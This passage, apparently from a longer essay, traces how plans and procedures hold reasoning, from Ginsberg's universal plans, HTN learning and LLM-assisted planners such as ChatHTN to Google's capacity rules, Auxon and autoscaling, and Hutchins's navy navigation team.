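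In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that universal plans are generally too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can execute immediately, so "think about what to do" does not count. An agent that can observe n independent yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ possible situations, and the plan needs an action for each.

Ginsberg argued that there are too few small circuits for most universal plans' tables to be compressed into one. With n sensors and a outputs, all of them on-off, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. A circuit of g two-input gates has 2g + a connections, each of which can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. Each gate is one of 16 types, so there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)^(2g+a) circuits. For a single output, the last column of the table below gives the smallest g at which this number reaches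 the number of plans. Nearly all plans need at least that many gates.

| Yes-or-no conditions | Situations | Time to write a response to each, at one a second | Gates that nearly every plan needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days | About 31,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years | About 20 million |

Ginsberg also doubted that only a few conditions would matter. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a sensible person eventually tries something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice may depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, and each such condition doubles the size of the table.

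People who write procedures therefore have a good reason to leave conditions out. Adding "does anyone still use this service?" to the server program would only increase its table from two rows to four, but adding it to a table of 30 conditions would add another billion rows. Even a complete table covers only combinations of the conditions its writer included.

### Replies to the objection

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions, but real tasks have structure. Ginsberg's argument would also imply that vision is impossible, because it would require a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

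Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. Chapman took one day to write Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the problem, in which it must copy any stack it is shown. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its decision-making circuit has only 152 gates.

Blockhead uses a few visual markers, which are pointers to places in an image. One marks the next block to copy, another marks a block with the same letter, and Blockhead uses a third to find the top of any pile on that block. If there is a pile, Blockhead moves its top block to the table and checks again. It never registers which blocks are in the pile, so it treats a vast number of arrangements as the same situation. The marker positions also serve as memory, whereas Ginsberg's universal plans respond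 only to current sensor readings.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as a way to save time by using more storage, keeping one reaction for each class of situations. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) calculated how much these classes reduce plan size. A world of N blocks has about Nᴺ states, but actual universal plans for it grow only as N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The saving comes from variables, which let a single entry about "block x" apply to every block.

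These replies show that a short procedure can cover an enormous number of situations if the task has the right structure. Someone still has to find that structure, as Chapman did for Blockhead by realizing that the contents of the pile do not matter. Chapman also acknowledged that Pengi, an earlier program with the same architecture, could not recognize some kinds of novel situation.

Ginsberg's conclusion was narrower than the article's subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea", suggests. Ginsberg denied that an agent could plan ahead for every possible situation, but not that it could do so for every reasonably likely one. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. Most procedures in organizations are of the second kind, so a person or program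 has to reason again when a situation is not covered.

### HTN-Maker works backwards from effects

Even a library that covers only the likely situations takes a lot of work to write. Bridge Baron's had 400 methods. In 2008, Chad Hogg, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and Ugur Kuter presented HTN-Maker, a program that learns methods from example plans. Its input includes the states that each plan passes through and a set of annotated tasks. A task in SHOP is only a name, but an annotated task also has preconditions and effects. For instance, the task of moving a package by truck might have the effect that the package is at its destination.

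The program looks for a sequence of actions that brings about a task's effects, then goes through the sequence from last to first. At each action, it removes from its list of needed facts those that the action makes true, and adds those that the action requires:

needs before = (needs after − facts the action adds) ∪ facts the action requires

Suppose that in one example a truck takes a package from a station to a depot in the same city.

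| Action, from last to first | Facts needed before the action |
|---|---|
| Unload the package at the depot | The truck is at the depot and the package is in the truck. |
| Drive from the station to the depot | The truck is at the station, the package is in the truck, and both places are in the same city. |
| Load the package at the station | The truck and the package are at the station, and both places are in the same city. |

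The last row provides the preconditions for a new method, and the three actions become its subtasks. HTN-Maker then replaces the specific package, truck and places with variables, so the method can apply to other packages, trucks and places. The recorded states may also describe the weather or the positions of other trucks, but the preconditions leave out those facts because none of the actions needs them.

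While working backwards, the program derives each action from a requirement. For example, it adds a step to load the package because unloading requires the package to be in the truck. The finished method keeps only the conditions and the actions. The task's annotation still records the effect they are meant to achieve, but the reasoning that connected them to it is not kept.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) recall in *ChatHTN* that methods learned from a single example always led to correct plans, but methods learned from several examples interacted in unexpected ways, and some of the resulting plans did not accomplish their tasks. The 2008 team therefore introduced verifier tasks. A verifier changes nothing in the world, and its preconditions are the effects of the task before it. If those effects are missing, the planner cannot execute the verifier and has to backtrack.

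### ChatHTN asks a language model when its methods run out

HTN-Maker depends on someone to provide examples. ChatHTN instead gets new decompositions from a language model during planning. It works like SHOP until it reaches a compound task for which none of its methods leads to a plan. It then takes these steps:

1. It sends ChatGPT the task with its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available operators, and requests a breakdown into steps.
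2. In another request, it has ChatGPT convert that breakdown into a list of operators.
3. It places the listed actions before the remaining tasks, with a verifier between them.
4. It computes the effects of the actions in order. If one of them is impossible, or the verifier fails, it rejects the list.

Any plan that ChatHTN returns achieves the stated effects of its tasks, even though ChatGPT often makes mistakes. The team also had to add verifiers after decompositions from hand-written methods, because those methods were reliable by themselves but sometimes failed in combination with ChatGPT's suggestions.

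Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN with GPT-4-turbo on package delivery, household chores, and search and rescue. With a complete method library, ChatHTN never called the model. When they made a problem unsolvable, GPT-4-turbo still generated action sequences, and ChatHTN rejected them all. They then removed either one method or all the methods for one task, and allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN found a plan in every test, usually on the first attempt and with no more than two calls. The main delivery task was the hardest, taking four attempts when all its methods were missing and five when only the second was missing. Tuning and testing cost about $30 in model fees for each domain.

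The verifiers rule out fewer plans than a good library does. If a task annotation says only "the traveller is in New York", the plan that begins with driving lessons would pass. If the stated effect of building a house is to have a house, a plan to buy one would also pass.

ChatHTN also calls ChatGPT only when its methods fail to produce a plan, so ChatGPT fills gaps in the library but does not review methods that still work. Suppose the engineer's library contains a task with the effect "at least two spares", and the company adds an operator for leasing servers. ChatGPT might suggest leasing if queried, but ChatHTN will not query it as long as the method for buying works.

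### Turning the model's answers into methods

The original ChatHTN did not reuse ChatGPT's answers. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, added a learner that turns successful answers into methods. In their example, a drone has to rescue two people, Maria and John, from the same location. ChatGPT supplies four steps for rescuing Maria: fly there, pick her up, fly back and drop her at a safe haven. If the verifier succeeds, the learner works backwards from the effect, as in the truck example, and replaces the names with variables. The planner can then use the new method for John, so it makes one call to ChatGPT instead of two.

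To test the learner, Xu and Muñoz-Avila started with complete method libraries for delivery and for search and rescue, and removed one method at a time. For each missing method, they ran ten random problems three times. Delivery problems involved five packages and took roughly 50 to 80 actions, and rescue problems involved five survivors and took roughly 20 to 50. The researchers deleted the learned methods after each problem, so learning could reduce the number of calls only within that problem.

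The planner consistently made fewer calls to the model with the learner than without it. A call takes several seconds, while decomposing a task with a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. The planner also solved at least as many problems, and often more, because fewer calls meant fewer chances of a wrong answer. If nine out of ten answers were correct, five independent calls would all return correct answers only 59% of the time.

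Both versions did badly without the method for the top-level task, since ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan at once. The learned methods are also limited to fixed lists of actions. From a solution for a place with two survivors, the learner produces a method for rescuing exactly two, and the planner has to call ChatGPT again when there are three. This learner could not have produced the method in keep-service that repeats its own task.

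### Learning from a series of practice problems

A later version of the system removes that restriction by letting the model's answers include compound tasks. The system can then build new methods from tasks it has already learned to do, so the order of learning matters. In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) have the system arrange its own practice, starting with operators and annotated tasks but no methods.

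A program generates a small random problem, and a language model writes a plan for it, listing the actions and which of them accomplish each task. The program simulates the plan and discards it if it fails. Otherwise, it turns each task into a separate practice problem that starts from the state just before that task's actions begin. For example, a delivery between two cities might consist of three actions for a truck, three for a plane and three for another truck. This gives one practice problem for each leg, followed by one for the whole delivery, by which point the learner should have methods for all the legs.

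The researchers compared this system with one that learned from practice problems chosen by an expert and one that learned only while solving the test problems. They used four domains: a factory, transportation, search and rescue, and "Mystery", which has the same logic as transportation but replaces its words with unrelated ones. The practice problems contained 32 to 54 facts and the test problems 308 to 2,082. Each system could make at most 30 requests to the model.

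| Source of practice problems | Result on the test problems |
|---|---|
| None | Solved transportation and search and rescue, but ran out of requests on medium and large problems in Factory and Mystery |
| Generated by the system | Had most of the necessary methods beforehand and learned the rest when needed |
| Chosen by an expert | Needed no further requests in any domain, at any size |

The system without practice often chose a decomposition that made sense for the current task but led to a dead end much later. It then had to backtrack step by step, querying the model repeatedly, until it found the mistake. The generated practice did not always save money. In transportation and in search and rescue, the system with practice used more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of a language model) in total than the one without. In the other two domains, its token use on small problems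 was comparable or lower.

The transportation and Mystery domains have the same logic, but without practice the system succeeded only in transportation, where the words are familiar. This is probably because the model had learned from its training text how people use trucks and planes. If so, some of the means-end knowledge in the resulting methods comes from those people, and the simulation checks that it works in the new domain.

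### Task networks as instructions for language models

A language model can also read a task network. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) contrasts the view that a plan is a program to execute with the view that following a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. Chapman explained in the reply to Ginsberg that instructions can leave a great deal out because an intelligent reader can work out how they apply to the situation at hand. SHOP treats its methods as programs, but a language model can treat them as instructions.

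Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, built an agent that reads task networks in plain English. For booking a trip, the network lists tasks such as choosing a departing flight and choosing somewhere to stay. The agent works on one task at a time by reading and writing files. When it considers a task finished, another call to a language model checks the files against a stated condition, for example that the notes contain the number and cost of a suitable flight. The agent moves on only if this check succeeds. Its methods have no preconditions, but the condition in each check serves as a subgoal, and the agent can work out how to achieve it.

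The researchers compared networks that people wrote, networks that Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, and no network. Each attempt could take up to 100 steps. For the travel test, they simplified an existing benchmark and selected 43 requests. The table gives the share of requests for which the agent completed everything up to each stage. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

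| Model | Task network | First flight | Both flights | Flights and hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70b | None | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 70b | Written by people | 53.5% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-oss 120b | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss 120b | Written by people | 81.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% |

In 20 problems about finding a dish for a list of ingredients, human-written networks raised GPT-oss 120b's success rate from 0% to 25% and Nemotron's from 50% to 80%. In a block-stacking test with up to nine blocks, GPT-oss 120b succeeded 70% of the time with a human-written network and less than 5% of the time without one. The much smaller GPT-oss 20b did better with such a network than the 120b model did without one.

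Hsiao and colleagues tested networks written by Gemini on block stacking and on a game about moving units around a map. The networks performed better than no network, but how they compared with human-written ones varied. The researchers attribute this to language models generally writing less specific networks than people do.

Some of the benefit came from compensating for the agent's weaknesses and had little to do with trip planning or block stacking. Without a network, GPT-oss 120b often kept rereading the request and the problem description until it ran out of steps, because it never took notes. The researchers reduced this problem in block stacking by adding to the goal that the agent should have notes on both files. A network with a note-taking step therefore contains knowledge about the agent as well as the task, and an agent without those weaknesses would gain less from it. This may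 also help explain why the human-written networks were more specific. People who have watched an agent repeat itself can write a step to prevent it, whereas Gemini received the problem description, the agent's instructions and two sample entries, but no record of how the agent had failed.

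## Google's rules for spare computing capacity

Google keeps its online services running with written rules, some of which programs execute exactly, while others leave some decisions to an intelligent reader. Its site reliability engineers (SREs) operate services such as Maps and write software to automate as much of that work as possible. They work to service level objectives, which are performance targets such as being available 99.99% of the time. When something breaks, the engineer on call consults a runbook, which Google calls a playbook.

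Google's *Introduction* to the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* points out that users cannot tell 100% availability from 99.999%, because their own laptops, home networks and power supplies fail far more often. The business therefore chooses a target below 100%, and the difference is the service's error budget. A 99.99% target allows about 4.3 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Developers can use the budget for risky launches, but once it is gone, releases may stop for the rest of the quarter. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in live systems, so stopping releases protects the service. An engineer can apply this rule by checking how much of the budget is left, without working out why changes are dangerous.

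### The threefold claim for playbooks

According to Google, thinking through the best response ahead of time and recording it in a playbook improves mean time to repair "roughly 3x" over improvising. A service that runs for F hours on average before it fails and takes R hours to repair is available F/(F + R) of the time. If it failed after every 720 hours of running, cutting repairs from three hours to one would raise availability from 99.59% to 99.86%.

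Google gives no data, source or measurement method for the threefold figure, so it is best read as an estimate from experienced engineers. The figure also does not show how much of the benefit comes from the playbook itself. An engineer who has thought through a failure while writing a playbook may repair it faster without opening the document again. Google's engineers also practise on simulated emergencies, and Google credits "the practiced on-call engineer armed with a playbook" in the introduction. A test of the document's effect would have to compare engineers who use it but had no part in writing it with equally trained colleagues who work without it.

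Playbooks also have limits that an average repair time does not show. Lindsey (2020), in *If You're Doing Runbooks, Do Them Well*, notes that they generally cover problems people already anticipate, and that teams sometimes write more runbooks when they should be fixing the underlying fault. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, complains of documents that are too detailed to maintain or search easily, often because the writer feared missing something. Ginsberg raised a similar objection about the size of Schoppers's universal plans, but people using a playbook must also find the right page during an outage, which a circuit does not require.

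In October 2026 Google published *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a complete rewrite of its earlier book. One chapter covers preventing incidents, including major outages in which no single component fails. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. Instructions for repairing a broken component don't help much when no component is broken. The readers of playbooks have also changed. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes AI agents that find and carry out playbooks, and agents can also write them.

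### How much spare capacity N+2 requires

Rules for spare capacity, or headroom, leave the reader less to interpret. *SRE Best Practices for Capacity Management* (Quesada Torres and Colish, 2020) explains the rules that Google's engineers use. A service often runs as several replicas, which are full copies in different regions. It has N+1 redundancy if it can carry its peak load with one replica down, and N+2 if it can do so with two down.

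Suppose there are R replicas of equal size and the load is L. With two replicas down, the other R − 2 must share the load, so each needs a capacity of L/(R − 2). The service as a whole then needs:

total capacity = L × R/(R − 2)

The table applies this to a load of 100 requests a second, rounding the capacity of each replica up to a whole number.

| Replicas | Replicas left with two down | Capacity of each | Total capacity |
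|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 3 | 34 | 170 |
| 10 | 8 | 13 | 130 |

Quesada Torres and Colish calculate that a team following the N+2 rule acquires three times the capacity it currently needs if it has three replicas, and 1.7 times if it has five. When nothing has failed, the service uses at most 33% of its capacity with three replicas and 59% with five. In practice the service needs still more capacity, because some software malfunctions before it reaches full load. They also see good reason to allow for surprises, such as a software library becoming slower.

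Google keeps two spares so that engineers can take a whole region out of service for maintenance and still survive an unplanned failure in another. The label "N+2" does not include this reason. If engineers found a way to do maintenance without closing a region, N+1 might be enough, and a service with five replicas could run with a capacity of 125, but a planner who knew only the rule would go on providing 170.

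A planner can apply the rule knowing only the expected load and the number of replicas, without knowing about maintenance, failures or what the service does. Unlike the keep-service library, the N+2 formula takes demand as an input, so a load of zero requires no capacity. The result stays the same when an outage starts to matter more or less, as when a company moves its payments elsewhere and keeps the old system as an archive that receives just as many requests.

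The formula works equally well for email, maps and video, so spare capacity is a good example of a means that serves many different ends, as in Bostrom's thesis. But a team at Google, like the stockroom clerk, can adopt the rule from people who recognized its usefulness earlier.

### Four requests for the same machines

*Software Engineering in SRE*, another chapter of Google's 2016 book, describes the traditional process for providing teams with machines. Teams forecast their demand, planners decide how to meet it, reviewers approve the plan, and engineers set up the machines when they arrive. A small change, such as a late delivery, can force planners to recheck the whole plan.

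A request usually reaches the planner as a number of processor cores in a particular cluster, which is a group of machines that Google manages together. The planner has to fit many such requests into limited capacity. By then, the reasons for the numbers and any flexibility in them are "long lost", partly because teams often simplify their requirements to keep planning manageable. Like a SHOP method, a spreadsheet with columns for cores and clusters has no place to record the reasons.

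Google illustrates what is missing with four capacity requests for an imaginary service, Foo. Each request after the first gives more of the reason for the previous one. Suppose that 50 cores can handle all of Foo's load in one region, and that the machines for cluster X will arrive three months late.

| Request | What the planner can do without cluster X |
|---|---|
| 50 cores in each of clusters X, Y and Z | Wait, or ask Foo's owners what else would do. |
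| 50 cores in each of any three clusters in the region | Use cluster W instead, if it has 50 cores free. |
| Enough capacity for the demand in each region, with N+2 redundancy | Change the number of clusters and the cores in each. |
| Five nines of reliability, meaning 99.999% availability | Change the level of redundancy as well. |

The third request can save many cores. Three clusters of 50 cores provide N+2 redundancy with 150 cores in total. Five clusters of 17 cores provide it with only 85, because any three of them have 51 cores between them. The first two requests rule out the five-cluster arrangement because they fix both the number of clusters and the cores in each.

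With the fourth request, the planner can check whether N+2 is the right level. Five nines allows 10 seconds of downtime in every million, or about five minutes a year. Suppose each cluster is down for a fraction q of the time, independently of the others. With three clusters of 50 cores, Foo is down only when all three are, which is q³ of the time. With five clusters of 17 cores, Foo is down whenever at least three are, which is roughly 10q³ of the time because there are ten ways to choose three clusters out of five.

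| Arrangement | Total cores | Seconds down per million if q is 1% | Seconds down per million if q is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of 50 (N+2) | 150 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Five clusters of 17 (N+2) | 85 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| Four clusters of 17 (N+1) | 68 | 592 | 6 |

Although the first two arrangements are both N+2, the one with fewer cores is down ten times as often. It barely meets the target when clusters are down 1% of the time. If that falls to 0.1%, N+1 with 68 cores is enough, but a planner who must provide N+2 cannot use this smaller arrangement.

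Real clusters do not fail independently. A faulty software release can take down every cluster that runs it, including any spares. Planning from an availability target therefore requires good information about how failures happen, which a planner may not have. This may explain why services at Google usually gain most by reaching the third request, while only "particularly sophisticated" ones aim for the fourth.

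Even the fourth request doesn't include the reason Foo needs five nines. Google treats the target as a product decision that depends on what availability users will accept, what alternatives they have and how their use changes with availability. If Foo's users would be just as satisfied with 99.9%, the planner couldn't tell from any of the four requests.

### How Auxon turns requirements into a plan

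Google's response was to build a program that could work from the later requests in the chain. A small group of software engineers and a technical program manager spent two years on this program, Auxon. When the chapter appeared, Google was using Auxon to plan many millions of dollars' worth of machines. Its inputs include:

- **Requirements:** a service's owner might ask for N+2 redundancy on each continent, or for frontend servers within 50 milliseconds of the backend servers. Owners can also rank requirements by priority.
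- **Dependencies:** Foo may need a storage service, Bar, within 30 milliseconds, and Bar may depend on further services.
- **Performance data:** these show how much of each resource a given amount of demand uses.
- **Demand forecasts:** one might give the expected queries per second on each continent.
- **Supply and prices:** these cover the machines that will be available in each place and what they cost there.

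Auxon turns all this into a linear program, a problem of finding numbers that minimize one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. If some of the numbers must be whole, as with counts of machines or yes-or-no choices about using a cluster, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program.

A much simplified version for Foo shows how this works. Let x_c be the number of cores that Foo gets in cluster c, p_c the price of a core there, and s_c the number available. The program is then:

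minimize Σ p_c x_c

subject to 0 ≤ x_c ≤ s_c for every cluster c, and

Σ x_c ≥ 50, summed over all clusters except i and j, for every pair of clusters i and j

The last condition requires N+2 redundancy, meaning that the remaining clusters must be able to carry the load if any two fail. With five clusters at equal prices and plenty of supply, the cheapest solution is 16.7 cores in each, or 83.3 in total.

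Suppose the fifth cluster becomes more expensive. Each core there replaces half a core in each of the other four, or two cores in all, so the fifth cluster is worth using only if its cores cost less than twice as much as the others. Above that price, the cheapest plan leaves it out and puts 25 cores in each of the other four. Nobody had to write a rule for this case, because a linear program searches every combination of numbers that satisfies its limits. SHOP2, by contrast, could not produce a plan that leased a server, because no method included leasing.

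If the machines for cluster X arrive late, an engineer can set the supply there to zero and run the program again. A change to one service can also affect the services it depends on. For example, if demand for Foo rises and each request to Foo causes two requests to Bar, the new plan also has to provide for the extra load on Bar.

The resulting allocation plan specifies which resources each service gets and where. It also lists any requirements that Auxon could not satisfy because there were too few machines or because requirements conflicted. When supply is short, Auxon uses the priorities to decide which requirements to meet. For instance, N+2 for Foo may matter more than N+1 for Bar. In the traditional process, planners often made such trade-offs case by case, and service owners could not see how they were made.

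### The goal that Auxon represents

Auxon is a goal-representing component because it holds a description of an end and uses it to choose means. The end is to meet the requirements at the lowest total cost. Google defines "intent" as the rationale for how an owner wants to run a service, but a typical entry, such as N+2 on each continent, states a subgoal without the owner's reason for wanting it.

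In the linear program, extra capacity only adds to the cost, so without any requirements the cheapest plan would be to acquire nothing. The plan includes spare cores because owners asked for N+2 or something similar, while Auxon's objective keeps the amount down. Omohundro described almost the opposite situation, in which agents' own goals lead them to gather more resources.

If Foo's users stop caring about outages, Auxon will keep providing N+2 until the owner changes the requirement. If they stop using Foo altogether, Auxon will keep setting machines aside for them until the forecast reflects the drop in demand, and then the plan will shrink.

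Auxon can nevertheless help an owner reconsider a requirement by showing how much capacity it takes. In the simplified example with five equally priced clusters, N+1 takes 62.5 cores and N+2 takes 83.3, so the second spare adds about 21 cores. The owner can then judge whether the added protection justifies the extra cores. Nobody could calculate this figure from the request for 50 cores in clusters X, Y and Z.

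### Budgets and approvals

One could object that people at Google still reason about spare capacity. Managers choose the availability targets, owners set the requirements, and someone has to approve the budget. On this view, Auxon and the N+2 rule are just tools that do some of the arithmetic for people who know what they want.

The objection is correct over a whole planning cycle. During that cycle, people at Google consider what reliability is worth and can change the targets. Reviewers ask whether a forecast is reasonable and whether the plan makes sense for the budget and the product. They would probably notice if an order was for a service with no users, which keep-service could not detect. Google's capacity planning is therefore a weaker example of acquiring resources without a live reasoner than the server library is.

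But an approval may show little more than that a person accepted the expense, because a reviewer can approve a purchase without repeating the reasoning behind it. The reviewer can check that three replicas with a load of 100 need a capacity of 300 under N+2, and that the budget covers it, without asking why the service needs N+2. In the traditional process, the reviewer may have had no easy way to find out. Someone who had only the request for 50 cores in three clusters could cut it by a third without realizing that this would leave Foo with N+1.

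People can also give their approval long before the purchase. Auxon's developers wanted other software to be able to carry out Auxon's allocation plans directly, by assigning resources and resizing services. Autoscaling goes further and removes the need to approve each plan.

### An autoscaling rule

An autoscaler adds or removes copies of a program as the load changes. Google counts the move from manual allocation and fixed forecasts to this kind of scaling among the main changes of the past decade, according to ＠IT's *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂 “システム運用の常識”はどう変わった？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new edition of the book. Kubernetes, open-source software that Google originally developed for running programs across many machines, uses this rule:

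new number of copies = ⌈current number × measured utilization / target utilization⌉

The brackets mean the result is rounded up. An engineer chooses the target and the minimum and maximum number of copies. Suppose the target is 70% of processor capacity, the minimum is 2 and the maximum is 50. If ten copies are running at an average of 91%, the formula gives 10 × 91/70 = 13, so the autoscaler starts three more. If the load later drops and the 13 copies average 14%, the autoscaler reduces them to three. With no load, the formula gives zero, but two copies keep running because that is the minimum.

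A target of 70% also leaves headroom, because a service running at 70% of its capacity can take about 43% more load (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). One reason to choose such a target is that new copies of the program take time to start. If the load grows by no more than 43% in that time, the existing copies can handle it until the new ones are ready. Start-up time plays the same role here as the supplier's delivery time in the stockroom. If an update makes the program start more slowly, 70% may become too high, but the rule doesn't include a start-up time that anyone could correct.

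Below the maximum, the autoscaler adds capacity without human approval. Suppose a fault in another program produces an endless stream of requests, more than even 50 copies could handle. With every copy at 100% utilization, the autoscaler goes from 13 copies to 19, then to 28, 40 and finally 50. The formula depends only on utilization, so pointless requests have the same effect as requests from customers. On a cloud platform that charges for use, nobody may question the extra copies until someone reads the bill.

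Google's workbook for reliability engineers recommends kill switches and manual overrides for autoscalers, as well as limits on what they can do. A limit, such as a maximum of 50 copies of a service, works even when nobody notices a problem in time to use the kill switch. The engineer who set the limit approved every increase up to 50 in advance, but the configuration file contains only the number.

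## A navy navigation team and its charts, forms and routines

Guiding a large navy ship into harbour takes up to ten people, all of whom have to think as they work, whereas an autoscaler runs without human thought once an engineer has set its target and limits. Most of the team can do their part without working out where the ship is, because charts, instruments and a fixed routine already contain much of the reasoning.

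Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, described a navigation team in detail after fieldwork aboard US Navy ships. He became interested in navigation teams in November 1980, when he was on a ship to study the crew who ran its steam engines and went up to the bridge, partly for fresh air. In 1984, as a psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego who was free to choose his subject, he chose navigation, which he knew from racing yachts. He meant to study how individuals think at work, and realized only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking depended on the team.

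He therefore treated the whole team, with its instruments and charts, as one system that computes the ship's position. In this approach, called distributed cognition, a group with its tools can have properties that its members lack and that nobody could predict from the members alone. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) still bases a model of how people analyse data on this approach, and cites the navigation team as Hutchins's standard example.

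### The fix cycle

Out at sea, one person usually does all the navigating. Near land, the crew must fix the ship's position so often that one person may not keep up, so a team takes over. On the helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the Palau (not its real name), the team normally fixed the position every three minutes. Two reviews of Hutchins's book, *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) and *Naval Collective Intelligence* (Shalizi, 1998), describe the cycle roughly as follows.

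1. The quartermaster in charge chooses three landmarks that are marked on the chart.
2. A member of the team announces the moment for the sightings over the intercom.
3. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight the landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale. They report each bearing, which is the direction of the landmark in degrees clockwise from north.
4. The bearing recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water.
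5. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a kind of protractor, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship is somewhere in the small triangle where the three lines cross.
6. From this position and the ship's heading and speed, the team estimates where the ship will be at the next fix.

The navigator and an assistant supervise the work, interpret the charts and logs, and give orders to the helmsman. Each person sees a different part of the process.

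| Person | Works with | Sees of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker | A landmark, a sight and a three-digit number | The view from one side of the ship, but not the chart |
| Bearing recorder | The numbers from both bearing takers, and the log | All three bearings, but only as numbers |
| Plotter | The three bearings, the hoey and the chart | The ship's position and track |
| Navigator | Charts and logs | The overall procedure, but mainly through what others have written down |

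Senior members may understand every job, but Keller and Bazerman stress that no one is aware of everything happening at any given moment. In a forum post, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner confirms that bridge teams worked this way on US Navy ships from 1972 to 1987. The mariner adds that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and in case visibility suddenly worsened. This team was a backup, much like the spare replica in a service with N+1 redundancy.

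### What the chart and instruments contain

A plotter can draw a line through a lighthouse on the chart because surveyors have already measured where the lighthouse is. The chart gives the result of their measurements without the measurements. The alidade's scale is connected to a gyrocompass, which uses a spinning wheel to find true north, so the bearing taker can read a true bearing without adding or subtracting anything. Hutchins describes this as spreading a computation over time, since earlier people worked out both partial results and the means of computing the rest.

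The log contains less knowledge about the sea, but it preserves numbers that would otherwise only be spoken. The plotter can check a doubtful bearing against it, and the recorder can see from a gap that a sighting is missing. The same records can serve as evidence in a lawsuit, which is a different end from navigating safely.

Like Cummins's directions to a house, the artifacts depend on their surroundings, but people have also altered those surroundings to suit the artifacts. Bruno Latour, the third reviewer in the symposium with Keller and Bazerman, notes that landmarks at the tip of Point Loma, near San Diego, are there because of the chart, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers put them there. A navy can keep its landmarks in place, unlike a parked car, which may have moved by the next evening.

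The procedure also requires three lines, although two are enough to fix a position and a team in a hurry might be tempted to leave out the third. *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989) explains that the third line reveals mistakes, because one wrong bearing enlarges the triangle the lines form. If a landmark is 2,000 yards away, a one-degree error shifts its line by about 35 yards and a ten-degree error by about 350. A plotter who knows only that there must be three lines, and not why, will still see that something is wrong.

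Traditional navigators in Micronesia have to learn in training much of what the navy keeps on paper and in instruments. They watch how islands beside their route appear to move against the stars, and where there is no suitable island, they imagine one. Hutchins argues that they and the navy's navigators solve the same problem of finding a position, but with different representations.

### The three-minute rule

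The team also needs the ship's speed. A navigator could calculate it from distance and time, with or without a calculator. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, describes a much easier method for fixes three minutes apart. The navigator measures the distance between the fixes in yards and divides by 100 to get the speed in knots. For example, a ship that has covered 1,500 yards is making 15 knots.

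The rule works because a knot is one nautical mile per hour, and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. If the ship covers D yards in three minutes, its speed is therefore

20D yards per hour = 20D/2,000 knots = D/100 knots.

A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so the true speed in the example is 14.8 knots. The rule overstates speed by a little over 1%, which rarely matters when someone is estimating the ship's position three minutes ahead.

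The user doesn't need to know any of this. The rule is an action that works only if the fixes are three minutes apart and the distance is in yards. The team's routine ensures the three-minute interval without anyone having to think about it. If either condition changes, a user who knows only the division will get a wrong answer. The table shows the results for a ship making 15 knots, taking a nautical mile as 2,000 yards.

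| Time between fixes | Unit of distance | Distance measured | Speed according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes | Yards | 1,500 | 15 knots |
| Two minutes | Yards | 1,000 | 10 knots |
| Six minutes | Yards | 3,000 | 30 knots |
| Three minutes | Metres | 1,372 | 13.7 knots |

A user who knows how the rule was derived can adapt it to other intervals between fixes. If the ship travels D yards in t minutes, its speed in knots is 60D/(2,000t), or 0.03D/t, so a user with two-minute fixes should multiply the distance by 0.015.

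Navigators also have slide rules and nomograms for this calculation. A nomogram is a diagram with several printed scales, on which a straight line through two known values crosses a third scale at the answer. According to AcaWiki, Hutchins holds that such tools turn the task into one where the answer is easy to see, rather than amplifying the user's abilities. This fits Kirsh's measure of explicitness, because laying a ruler across the nomogram adds no information to the distance and time but leaves the reader less computing to do.

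### A procedure applied to the wrong problem

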